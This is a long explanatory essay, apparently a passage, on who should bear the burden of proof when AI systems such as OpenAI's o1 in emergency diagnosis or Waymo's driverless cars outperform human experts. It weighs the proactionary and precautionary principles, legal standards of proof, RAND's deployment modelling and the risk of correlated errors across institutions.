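# Who Should Bear the Burden of Proof When an AI Outperforms Human Experts

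## What a burden of proof is, and what it means for an AI to outperform experts

A burden of proof is a duty to produce evidence for a claim, and the risk of losing if that evidence is inconclusive. AI systems now score better than trained professionals on many tests, but there is much less evidence about what happens when people rely on these systems. So somebody has to decide whether to use them before the evidence is conclusive, and people disagree about who should have to prove what.

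*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, compared doctors with o1, a large language model from OpenAI that works through a problem in steps before it answers. o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) listed possible diagnoses for 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital, based on the patients' records. Using only what the hospital knew at triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians.

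### How the o1 study worked

The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in the most detail. The researchers randomly selected patients from a two-week period whom the hospital had later admitted to a general medicine ward or intensive care. They cut off each record at three points: triage, examination by the emergency physician, and admission. The triage file held the patient's age and sex, main complaint, vital signs, means of arrival, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. The models and the two physicians got the same text, and only the top five diagnoses on each list counted.

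Two other attending physicians, who both co-wrote the study, read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists from zero to five, counting a four or a five as a success. They did not know who had written which list, because software had put them all into a common format. This blinding seems to have worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4% when asked to guess whether a list came from a human or a machine. The graders gave the same score 54% of the time, which the paper rates as moderate agreement, and discussed the cases where they differed.

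| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The triage row corresponds to successes in 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at the third.

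(Some press coverage, including Fortune (2026), credited this result to o1-preview, an earlier version of the model. The emergency comparison used o1 itself. The study's five other experiments, on written cases, used o1-preview.)

The results of those other experiments are more mixed than the abstract suggests. On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. On six older diagnostic cases it scored 97% against 74%, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, meaning conditions that do serious harm if missed.

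Brodeur and colleagues concluded that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. They called for prospective trials, which enrol patients in advance and follow what happens to them. They described the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, and the word "superhuman", which is in the preprint's title, does not appear in the published text. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). In June he told Narang that this did not mean deploying it would make a difference to patient care (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*).

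OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and had replaced it with stronger models by the time the paper came out, so the 67.1% is best read as a minimum for what current models can do on this task. Later in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, two specialist medical systems, Mira from Germany and Amie from Google, reasoned about cases as well as physicians did and did better on some of the diagnostic and treatment tasks. The patients were simulated and existed only as text.

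### What "outperforms" has to specify

A claim that an AI outperforms doctors is incomplete without a task, a comparator (the human performance or existing practice it is measured against), a reference standard (what counts as the right answer) and a scoring method. In the Boston study, the task was to write a five-item list from a file, the comparator was two people, and the reference standard was the judgment of two colleagues who had read the whole record.

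Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, criticized the first two of these the day after publication, in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* She pointed out that the two physicians were internists, not emergency doctors. They did worse than the model at the two stages emergency doctors normally lead, and about as well at admission, which is internists' usual work. She also objected that a good emergency list can lose marks under this scoring, because an emergency doctor with five slots for a patient with chest pain will fill them with conditions that could kill the patient, even when heartburn is likelier. She would have measured how often each side missed a deadly condition. The model also worked from notes the emergency team had gathered and did not examine any patients itself.

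The first objection is a serious problem for the headlines, and NPR corrected its own. But it doesn't show that emergency doctors would have outperformed the AI, since nobody tested them. The second objection seems more damaging, because it would still apply if the study were rerun with a better comparison group.

Choosing a different test can even reverse the conclusion. Arya Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham took models through cases stage by stage and found them good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses at the open-ended start of a case, where o1 had its widest lead in Boston. The two results may not contradict each other, because one good entry out of five counted as success in Boston and an "appropriate" list sounds like a stricter standard. Still, someone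 who had read only one of these studies would think the matter more settled than it is. Drogt and colleagues had already complained in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024) that such claims often lack specificity and context.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the obligation to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. In arguments about AI, people usually mean both.

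The case itself is a neat demonstration of why the second part matters. Brian Schaffer's parents thought that their school district's plan for his learning disabilities was inadequate. They paid for a private school and asked the district to cover the cost. After a three-day hearing an administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden on whoever seeks relief, so the parents lost after all.)

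Suppose a hospital wants to show o1's list to its triage nurses, but nobody has run a trial on whether this helps or harms patients. Given the same evidence, the nurses don't get the list if the hospital has to prove benefit, but they do if objectors have to prove harm.

The Court remarked that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced, which would mean that the burden of proof seldom decides the outcome. That is plausible after three days of testimony, but less so for a new AI system, because the trial of the system that would settle the question has often not been run.

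The ordinary legal default, which puts the burden on the party who wants to change the status quo, is also hard to apply to AI. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model changes the status quo, but so does a legislature that bans a tool already in use, and each can describe the other as the one asking for a change.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to meet it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) concerned only this standard. Everyone accepted that an employer has to prove that its workers are exempt from overtime pay. The lower courts had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence, but the justices unanimously held that the usual civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), was enough. American courts keep the higher standard mostly for cases where a mistake would be especially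 grave, such as revoking someone's citizenship or committing a person to a psychiatric hospital.

Two people can agree that the hospital must justify using o1 and still disagree about whether a study of 76 records is enough to do so. Some disputes that seem to be about who has to prove something are probably about how much proof is enough.

### Three questions that get run together

A developer builds a system, and a deployer (a hospital, a firm, an agency) uses it. One question is whether the deployer may use it. The relevant comparison is between care with the system and care without it. At a short-staffed hospital at night, care without the system could be much worse than the care two Boston attendings would provide.

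Whether a professional *must* use the system is a separate question. A duty would make it a fault not to use the system, so it requires evidence that ordinary practitioners do better with it than without it, under conditions like their own. Permission to use the system doesn't imply a duty to use it. Doctors are allowed to prescribe many drugs that nobody would blame them for not prescribing.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), by the Munich philosopher Benjamin Lange, addresses whether someone may overrule a *particular output*. Lange begins with the track-record argument: if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you do best to adopt its answer outright, because mixing in your own judgement will lower your accuracy on average. He thinks this goes too far for AI, partly because a machine gives few signs of when a question is beyond its competence. In his view, users should defer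 by default but may hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The fourth will come up constantly in an emergency room, because nurses can observe things about a patient that are missing from the model's input.

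Average accuracy does little to answer this last question. At triage o1 failed on 25 of the 76 patients, and the better of the two physicians succeeded on 42. Those totals are equally consistent with the physician having the answer for none of o1's 25 failures or for all of them. Overruling the model would never have helped in the first case, but it could have helped a great deal in the second if the physician had known when to do it.

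### From a score to a decision

The argument from test score to deployment has two steps, and each can fail without the other.

The first goes from the test to field performance, or how well the system does in ordinary use with real users and cases. For o1, this means going from "it wrote better lists than two internists" to "patients get the right diagnosis sooner when staff have it". This is an empirical claim that a trial could test. Using real records instead of tidy teaching cases closes part of the gap, but a good part remains. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was a second opinion on paper, with no real-time decisions and no patients to manage.

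The Science paper reports that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 92% working alone on the six older diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, so doctors who used the model gained almost none of its advantage.

The second step is to conclude from field performance that using the system is permitted or required. A trial alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on how large a benefit is worth having and on who is harmed by the errors. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in the same Science Media Centre round-up that the study doesn't analyze where or for whom the model fails. A system could raise average performance while doing worse for elderly patients or people who speak little English, and someone would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

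Different people can carry the burden at each step. For example, the deployer could be required to establish field performance, and then anyone who still objects could be required to say why. The steps also don't have to come strictly in order. A prospective trial is a small, supervised deployment, so a rule requiring field evidence before any use would prevent people from collecting that evidence.

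There are broadly three positions on where the burden should lie:

- Opponents should have to show why a system that beats the experts must stay out of use. This is close to the proactionary principle, which protects the freedom to innovate, and Elizabeth Nolan Brown leans this way in Reason, where she sets the o1 result beside state laws against AI therapy and suggests that such models could improve outcomes "if we let them".
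- Deployers should have to show that the system is safe and useful in practice, whatever its scores. This is close to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which make the proponent of a risky activity prove its safety, and to the view of Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse, who wrote a commentary on the study for *Science* and argue in Open Forum's *Handle with care* that AI should meet standards comparable to those for doctors, with patient outcomes as the measure.
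- The burden should shift with the stakes and with the evidence already in hand, so that a second opinion which a doctor can ignore has less to prove than a system that acts alone.

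## The case for making opponents of deployment prove their objection

The argument that objectors should bear the burden of proof long predates any AI that could compete with a doctor. The best-known version is the proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More developed from a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, a group that favoured using technology to overcome human limits.

### More's principle and its successors

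In version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More starts from the claim that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity. He concludes that the burden of proof "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". He announces nine component rules and then lists ten, of which the burden rule comes first. The others are roughly:

- Objectivity: make explicit forecasts, disclose how you made them, choose disinterested experts and have somebody argue the other side.
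- Comprehensiveness: consider all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities lost by giving up the technology.
- Openness: take into account the interests of everyone affected, and let them contribute.
- Simplicity: use no more complicated a method than you need.
- Triage: deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
- Symmetrical treatment: judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
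- Proportionality: consider restrictions only if the harm is both significantly likely and severe, and keep them in proportion to it.
- Prioritization: among side effects, put immediate threats before distant ones and irreversible harms before passing ones.
- Renewal: set a trigger for revisiting the decision.

A later version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2008), adds that restrictions should apply as narrowly as possible.

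An innovator who follows More has a fair amount of work to do, but More doesn't make the burden of proof depend on whether that work gets done. A company that skips the forecasts and ignores the people affected has broken his rules, but anyone who wants to stop it still has to prove their case.

More's main complaint about the precautionary principle is that its users imagine the worst a new technology could do and assume that going without it does no damage. He considers it illegitimate to require, as the Wingspread Declaration of 1998 does, that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". He prefers the common law, which lets people act and holds them liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. According to Econlib (2007), the unseen progress lost by blocking change is as much a cost as the visible losses from allowing it.

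The principle covers any new technology, including ones that work badly. The case for an AI that outperforms experts should be stronger, because a good score is some evidence of a benefit. The triage rule also supports deploying it, because misdiagnosis by doctors is a known and proven threat, while many of the ways a diagnostic model might fail in use are still hypothetical.

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska built a political programme on the proactionary principle in their book *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), Fuller wants the principle to become the default for legislation. He pictures humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but keeps his losses bearable and learns from them. The state would encourage people to take risks, monitor and publicise the results, and compensate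 those who are hurt. In *The Proactionary Principle*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, he reports the proactionary view that restricting risk is itself risky because it prevents experiments that people learn from, though he allows that its holders may overstate their case.

The comparison with a gambler is flawed because a gambler bets his own money, while a hospital that deploys a diagnostic model is partly betting with its patients' health. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) make this point about fossil fuels in *Knowing and acting*, where they argue that how much people want to know before anyone acts depends on whether they stand to gain from the activity or to drink the contaminated water. Compensating harmed patients would partly answer this objection, but someone has to arrange it before the model is deployed.

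The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case with few qualifications in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives and, as Fortune (2023) quoted him, that deaths which a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) highlighted his view that medicine is in "the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. A Fortune article (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in medicine, and raised the question of lives that AI might end.

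Some U.S. states now want to slow AI down and have passed laws against AI therapy. The lives that AI might end are a harder problem for Andreessen's argument. To know that a blocked system would have prevented a death, we would have to know that the system works, and the two sides usually disagree about that.

More applied his principle to AI in 2023 and wrote that precautionary regulation reduces learning because it forbids trial and error. The futurist David Wood disagreed with this emphasis in *The rise of AI beware binary thinking* (2023). He wrote that people who worry about an AI catastrophe think society can steer how companies develop and deploy advanced AI, and are not asking for a halt to all of it. Under More's proportionality rule, an opponent who wants to attach a condition to a system should have less to prove than one who wants to ban it.

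### Delay as a cost

The delay argument starts from the fact that doctors and drivers sometimes make mistakes that kill people. A system that makes fewer mistakes would save some of those people. Waiting a month for better evidence therefore means that some people die who would have been saved, and whoever asks for the delay should have to justify it.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger, made this argument about driverless cars in the New York Times in December 2025. He based it on data from Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the central passage in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Slotkin wrote that researchers sometimes stop a clinical trial early because the treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo.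 He thought the crash data justified a similar response.

In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol followed this with *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, published on Doximity, a professional network for doctors. Eighteen other clinicians, including a former U.S. surgeon general, signed it at the start. They wrote that more than 100 Americans die in crashes every day, and that when a treatment shows a benefit this large, doctors "work to change the standard of care". They asked state and local governments to remove "unwarranted regulatory barriers" and named New York, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Washington state and Washington, D.C. as places blocking the cars or trying to. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* pointed out that Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study the letter relies on. Slotkin says that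 neither he nor Topol is paid for their advocacy or has a financial interest in a driverless-car company.

### Whether the rules for stopping trials support Slotkin

A trial that can stop early has a control group. Researchers assign patients at random, so the groups should differ only in the treatment. An independent committee usually checks the results at points fixed in advance. The committee needs a much stricter threshold than normal, because every look is another chance to see a benefit that isn't there. Five looks at the ordinary 5% level give about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate the benefit, since they stop when the results look unusually good.

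Waymo's record doesn't come from a randomized trial. Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or to human drivers, and the control group is a statistical benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo is Murder*, an angry blog post about Slotkin's essay, calls the trial analogy dishonest partly for this reason.

The lack of a control group is in principle a serious defect, but it matters less when the effect is very large. The letter cites a 92% reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or worse. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the human trips would have to be about twelve times as risky for reasons unrelated to who was driving, which is hard to believe of trips in the same areas. Slotkin's claim about serious injuries is therefore fairly well supported even without a control group.

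The evidence is weaker for deaths. Michael Barnard, who agrees with Slotkin that the cars needn't be perfect, explains why in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025). Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and Waymo's data at the time covered 96 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a better than one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Barnard also notes that the miles came from a few cities and a limited range of weather. He thinks strong confidence about deaths will take billions of miles.

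Schneier sets Slotkin's essay beside the opposite analogy, from someone who co-wrote the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. This writer argues that if as many people had died in a drug trial as have died in tests of autonomous vehicles, somebody would have halted it. Several commenters on Schneier's post replied, rightly it seems, that patients die in cancer trials all the time, and that the reason to stop a trial is that more of them are dying with the drug than without it.

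The analogy has a bigger problem as an argument for putting the burden on opponents. In medicine, a drug's maker has to prove that the drug works, and a trial stops early for benefit when the maker has done so ahead of schedule. So if Slotkin is right, Waymo has met its burden, but it doesn't follow that opponents should have had the burden from the beginning.

The letter fits this reading. Its signatories want deployment "where the data supports it" and federal rules requiring every operator to report its crashes and miles, with independent audits against police, insurance and medical records. They also say that driverless systems are not all equivalent, so Waymo's record doesn't support deploying the cars of a competitor that publishes less data. Nor does it support deploying o1 at triage, where there is no trial to stop.

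### RAND's model of deploying early

Slotkin could point to a very large effect, but in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND asked what to do when the machine is only slightly better. They compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that they ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve.

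Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the permissive policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them. It could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

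If self-driving cars are 10% safer than human drivers and cover a tenth of all miles, road deaths fall by 1%, or about 390 a year at the 2024 level of 39,000. To save hundreds of thousands of people, the cars have to become both much more common and much safer. Kalra and Groves expect early deployment to make this happen sooner, because the cars improve through use. If they are wrong, the case for deploying early is probably much weaker, though it doesn't vanish.

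The model also assumes that the cars are known to be 10% safer. Over 24 billion miles, human drivers would have about 240 fatal crashes and cars that are 10% safer would have about 216. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 15 in either direction, so even 24 billion miles would be barely enough to tell the two apart. A year earlier, RAND researchers had published a calculation that proving safety by test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces.

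An opponent who had to prove that the cars are 10% *more* dangerous would need a similar distance of driving data. When the difference in fatal crashes is small, then, neither side can prove its case before deployment, and whoever carries the burden loses, as the Schaffers found in their dispute with the school district. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they can be counted sooner, but a regulator who relies on them has to assume that deaths will follow the same pattern.

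Janet Fleetwood, a professor of public health at Drexel, had objected in the university's *Quick-Take* (2017) that projections of lives saved assume a near-ideal implementation with few software failures. This seems less damaging to RAND's forecast than to more optimistic ones, because RAND's permissive policy allows the cars on the road while they still crash nearly as often as people do. Barnard's objection is harder to dismiss. He expects cheap driverless taxis to increase total driving and to replace some walking and public transport. If cars were 10% safer per mile but people travelled 11% further in them, no lives would be saved.

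### What people would get without the machine

People who hold this position say that an AI should be compared with whatever would happen without it. A driverless taxi replaces an ordinary driver, who may be tired or drunk, and a diagnostic model in a clinic without a doctor may replace nothing. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, the interviewer asked Slotkin about Waymos that had illegally passed stopped school buses. He agreed this was serious, and added that the alternative is human drivers, who do it hundreds of thousands of times a year.

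One objection is that switching to a car that is 10% safer than the average human driver could put a sober and careful driver at more risk, because drunk and reckless drivers make the average worse. But the careful driver isn't the only person at risk. A cyclist can't choose who is behind the wheel of the next car, so the average is the relevant comparison for the cyclist.

What people get now can also be improved without AI. Slotkin himself mentions in a later essay that Helsinki lowered its speed limits over decades and then went a year without a road death. Barnard adds that buses and trains usually have about a tenth as many deaths per passenger mile as cars. The signatories of the open letter accept this and want those improvements too. Still, a government that has neglected its roads or clinics has made them easier for a machine to outperform, and More's comprehensiveness rule would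 require the government to consider the other ways of improving them.

The argument has another weakness in medicine. The Boston study is poor evidence about a clinic without a physician, because o1 relied on notes from hospital staff, and such a clinic may have nobody to write them.

### The double standard

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation first. The team couldn't keep up with the requests, and cars sat waiting at intersections. Slotkin notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that this made the local news although nobody was hurt. About 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and those deaths did not make the news.

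Slotkin thinks people judge the machine against an idealised version of themselves, since nearly every driver believes they are above average. People also lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Even Slotkin wondered whether he had been too certain when, a month after his New York Times essay, he sat in a Waymo that had stopped behind a dumpster.

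The same argument applies to critics' objection that nobody can see how a neural network reaches its answer. A doctor can't fully show how she recognised a disease either, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her diagnosis. Patients trust her because of her training and her record.

Slotkin gives the airbag as an example of a better response. Early airbags injured or killed some people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults who were sitting too close. Regulators let carmakers reduce the force and left the airbags in the cars.

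People tolerate human error only within limits, though. They make drivers pass a test, and they fine, sue and sometimes imprison them for their errors. Doctors spend years under supervision before they can practise alone. Humans also have to prove themselves first, so a rule that treated machines exactly like people would leave the burden on the deployer. Someone on Slotkin's side can answer that a driving test takes less than an hour, and that Waymo has produced far more evidence than any new driver. That answer is good for driving but weaker for medicine, because a medical model that passes the exams has done only the part of a doctor's training that comes before the supervised work.

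Another difference is that the cars in a fleet share their faults. *Waymo is Murder* mainly objects that a bug in every car at once is not comparable to the scattered mistakes of many different people. The blackout is a mild example, since the cars ran the same software and depended on the same remote team. Slotkin's reply, from the school bus case, is that a company can correct the whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do with human drivers. Both points are true. Which one matters more depends on how much harm a shared fault does before somebody notices it.

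### The reversal test

The last argument is that people resist the better machine because they are used to not having it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% preferred their current service and only 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

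Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If they think decreasing it would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level can't be improved on in either direction. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level happened to be one. If they have no explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord were writing about technologies that would raise human intelligence, not about AI.

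Suppose a hospital has used a diagnostic model at triage for two years, and its staff catch more serious illness than they did before. If a new manager proposed going back to the staff's unaided judgement, most people would want a very good reason. Yet nobody asks the managers of a neighbouring hospital that never installed the model why they accept the worse result every day.

The original test needs a quantity that can increase or decrease, so it doesn't quite fit the neighbouring hospital, which uses no AI at triage and can't use less. It fits better in a city that has some driverless taxis and whose council wants neither more nor fewer.

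Bostrom and Ord extend their argument to address people who object to the costs of change itself. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy makes up the loss. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to poison the water again to keep intelligence level. Similarly, a hospital might lose its most experienced nurses, install a model that restores its earlier accuracy, and then get the nurses back. Hardly anyone would switch the model off to stop accuracy from rising.

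The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognised, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord accept that high transition costs, or a possible loss much larger than the possible gain, can justify keeping the status quo.

In the hospital example, the two sets of managers also know different things. One hospital has two years of its own results. The other has different patients and staff, so its managers can only guess whether the results would carry over, and they could reasonably wait without being biased. A defender of the test can reply that this is a good explanation, and that the test requires nothing more. But then the burden on opponents is quite light, because they only have to give a reason, not run a trial.

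Bostrom and Ord also assume that the enhancement is medically safe, and ask only whether its long-term consequences would be good. In the debate over AI triage, people mostly disagree about whether the system is safe to use. The reversal test is therefore a serious challenge to someone who agrees that the system works but still wants to keep it out, but not much of one to someone who doubts that it works.

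## The case for keeping the burden on those who deploy

People who doubt that a high-scoring system will work in practice often appeal to the precautionary principle (roughly, "better safe than sorry"). According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, scholars have counted at least 19 definitions of the principle, and only the stronger ones require anyone to provide evidence of safety.

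### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

In 1992, governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. When there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof, so a government could follow it and still expect the public to show that a product is dangerous.

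In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a strong version of the precautionary principle. Their statement, which the convening organisation, the Science and Environmental Health Network, published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent, in the clause that More attacked. Participants complained that regulators gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove afterwards what had hurt them. The statement also requires an examination of every alternative, including no action, which is close to More's own rule of comprehensiveness.

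The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between the two. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before they can sell them, so the law treats these products as dangerous until the business shows otherwise. For most other products, a consumer group or a public authority may have to show the danger. The Commission was willing to move the burden to the producer case by case, but refused to do so as a general rule. It also rejected zero risk as a goal and told officials to compare the costs of acting with the costs of doing nothing. Even for products that need approval, it allowed an exception for tests, so a strict rule doesn't have to stop people from collecting the evidence it requires.

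Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a well-known critique by an American law professor, borrows a classification of the different versions from Richard Stewart. In order of strictness:

- Regulators may act against a possible serious harm without being certain of it.
- Regulators leave a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- People behind a possibly harmful activity must use the best available technology, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
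- Regulators ban the activity, unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk.

A technology requirement and a ban both put the burden of proof on the proponent, but only a ban keeps the product away from people until the proponent meets it. A hospital could therefore bear that burden for o1 and still use it, as long as it kept the best available safeguards in place until it showed that they were unnecessary.

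Hathcock (2000), who worked for a trade group of supplement makers, objected in *The Precautionary Principle* that "proof of safety" is an impossible demand. This is true if proof means certainty, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls that reading a common misconception, because defenders of the reversed burden want proponents to show safety only up to some threshold. A hospital can't prove that o1 will never contribute to a death, but it could show in a trial that patients did no worse with it.

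Quoting the precautionary principle is not enough to settle who has the burden. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that most experts don't think the principle requires a ban or a reversed burden of proof, so someone who wants deployers to carry the burden needs further reasons.

### Rules for deciding and rules for weighing evidence

Some philosophers treat the precautionary principle as a rule for choosing between actions, usually maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. Suppose that showing o1's list to triage nurses would save ten lives a year if it helps them and cause four deaths a year if it misleads them, and that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Maximin rules out showing the list, because doing so could cause four deaths a year, while withholding it would change nothing.

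A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best that the hospital could have achieved. If the hospital shows the list, it may regret four deaths. If it doesn't, it may regret ten. So under minimax regret, the hospital should show the list. Each rule has defenders who consider it precautionary.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases where people know little or nothing about the probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face a realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome. Medical AI doesn't meet the second condition, because people care a great deal about saving ten lives, so maximin is a poor reason to keep an AI that diagnoses better than doctors out of a hospital.

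Other philosophers treat the principle as a rule about evidence. Scientists normally set their tests to avoid false alarms, even if this means missing some real effects. A regulator might prefer to risk more false alarms, because believing that a dangerous product is safe can be disastrous. Toxicologists do something similar when they divide the dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100, before calling it acceptable for people. A regulator could likewise treat o1's lead of about 12 percentage points at triage as half that size until a trial measures it.

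Critics object that discounting the evidence on one side will distort people's beliefs over time. Defenders reply that a regulator can act on a cautious assumption without believing it. This seems right, as long as the regulator drops the assumption when better data arrive.

### The developer has the data

A developer knows what data it used to train its model and which cases the model got wrong in internal tests. A hospital that uses the model knows what happened to its patients afterwards. A patients' group that objects to the model usually knows none of this, so if it has the burden of proof, it will tend to lose even when it is right.

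The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Alessandra Arcuri's argument that a company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but might deliberately avoid studying it if the product counts as safe until proven otherwise.

Suppose one driverless-car company publishes its crashes and miles, as Waymo does, and another publishes nothing. The secretive company has the advantage if objectors have to prove danger, because they have no data to use against it, but it stays off the road if companies have to prove safety. This is probably the best argument for putting the burden on deployers and developers, and it holds whether or not the machine is better than the people it replaces.

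A company that pays for the evidence has an interest in making it look good, so somebody independent has to check it. The argument also supports the burden of production much better than the burden of persuasion. If the developer and the hospital hand over everything they have and the evidence is still evenly balanced, nobody is hiding anything, so having held the data is no reason for them to lose. Arcuri herself would have opponents offer some evidence that the activity might do serious or irreversible harm, and proponents supply information about it.

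### The same flaw at every site

Hospitals that all run the same model will all make its mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers all planting one crop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the concern that errors become perfectly correlated across institutions, which removes the benefit of having many decision-makers.

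This could matter even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient a week with a certain infection. In one scenario, each hospital relies on a different doctor, and each doctor independently misses 10% of cases. In the other, all the hospitals use one model. It catches every case in nine weeks out of ten, but in the tenth, a strain with unusual symptoms is spreading and the model misses all 100.

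| | 100 independent doctors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average misses per week | 10 | 10 |
| Misses in most weeks | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Bad weeks | 20 or more misses, about once in ten years | 100 misses, about five times a year |
| Chance that two hospitals in a row both miss a patient | 1% | 10% |
| Average weekly harm, if harm is the square of the misses | 109 | 1,000 |

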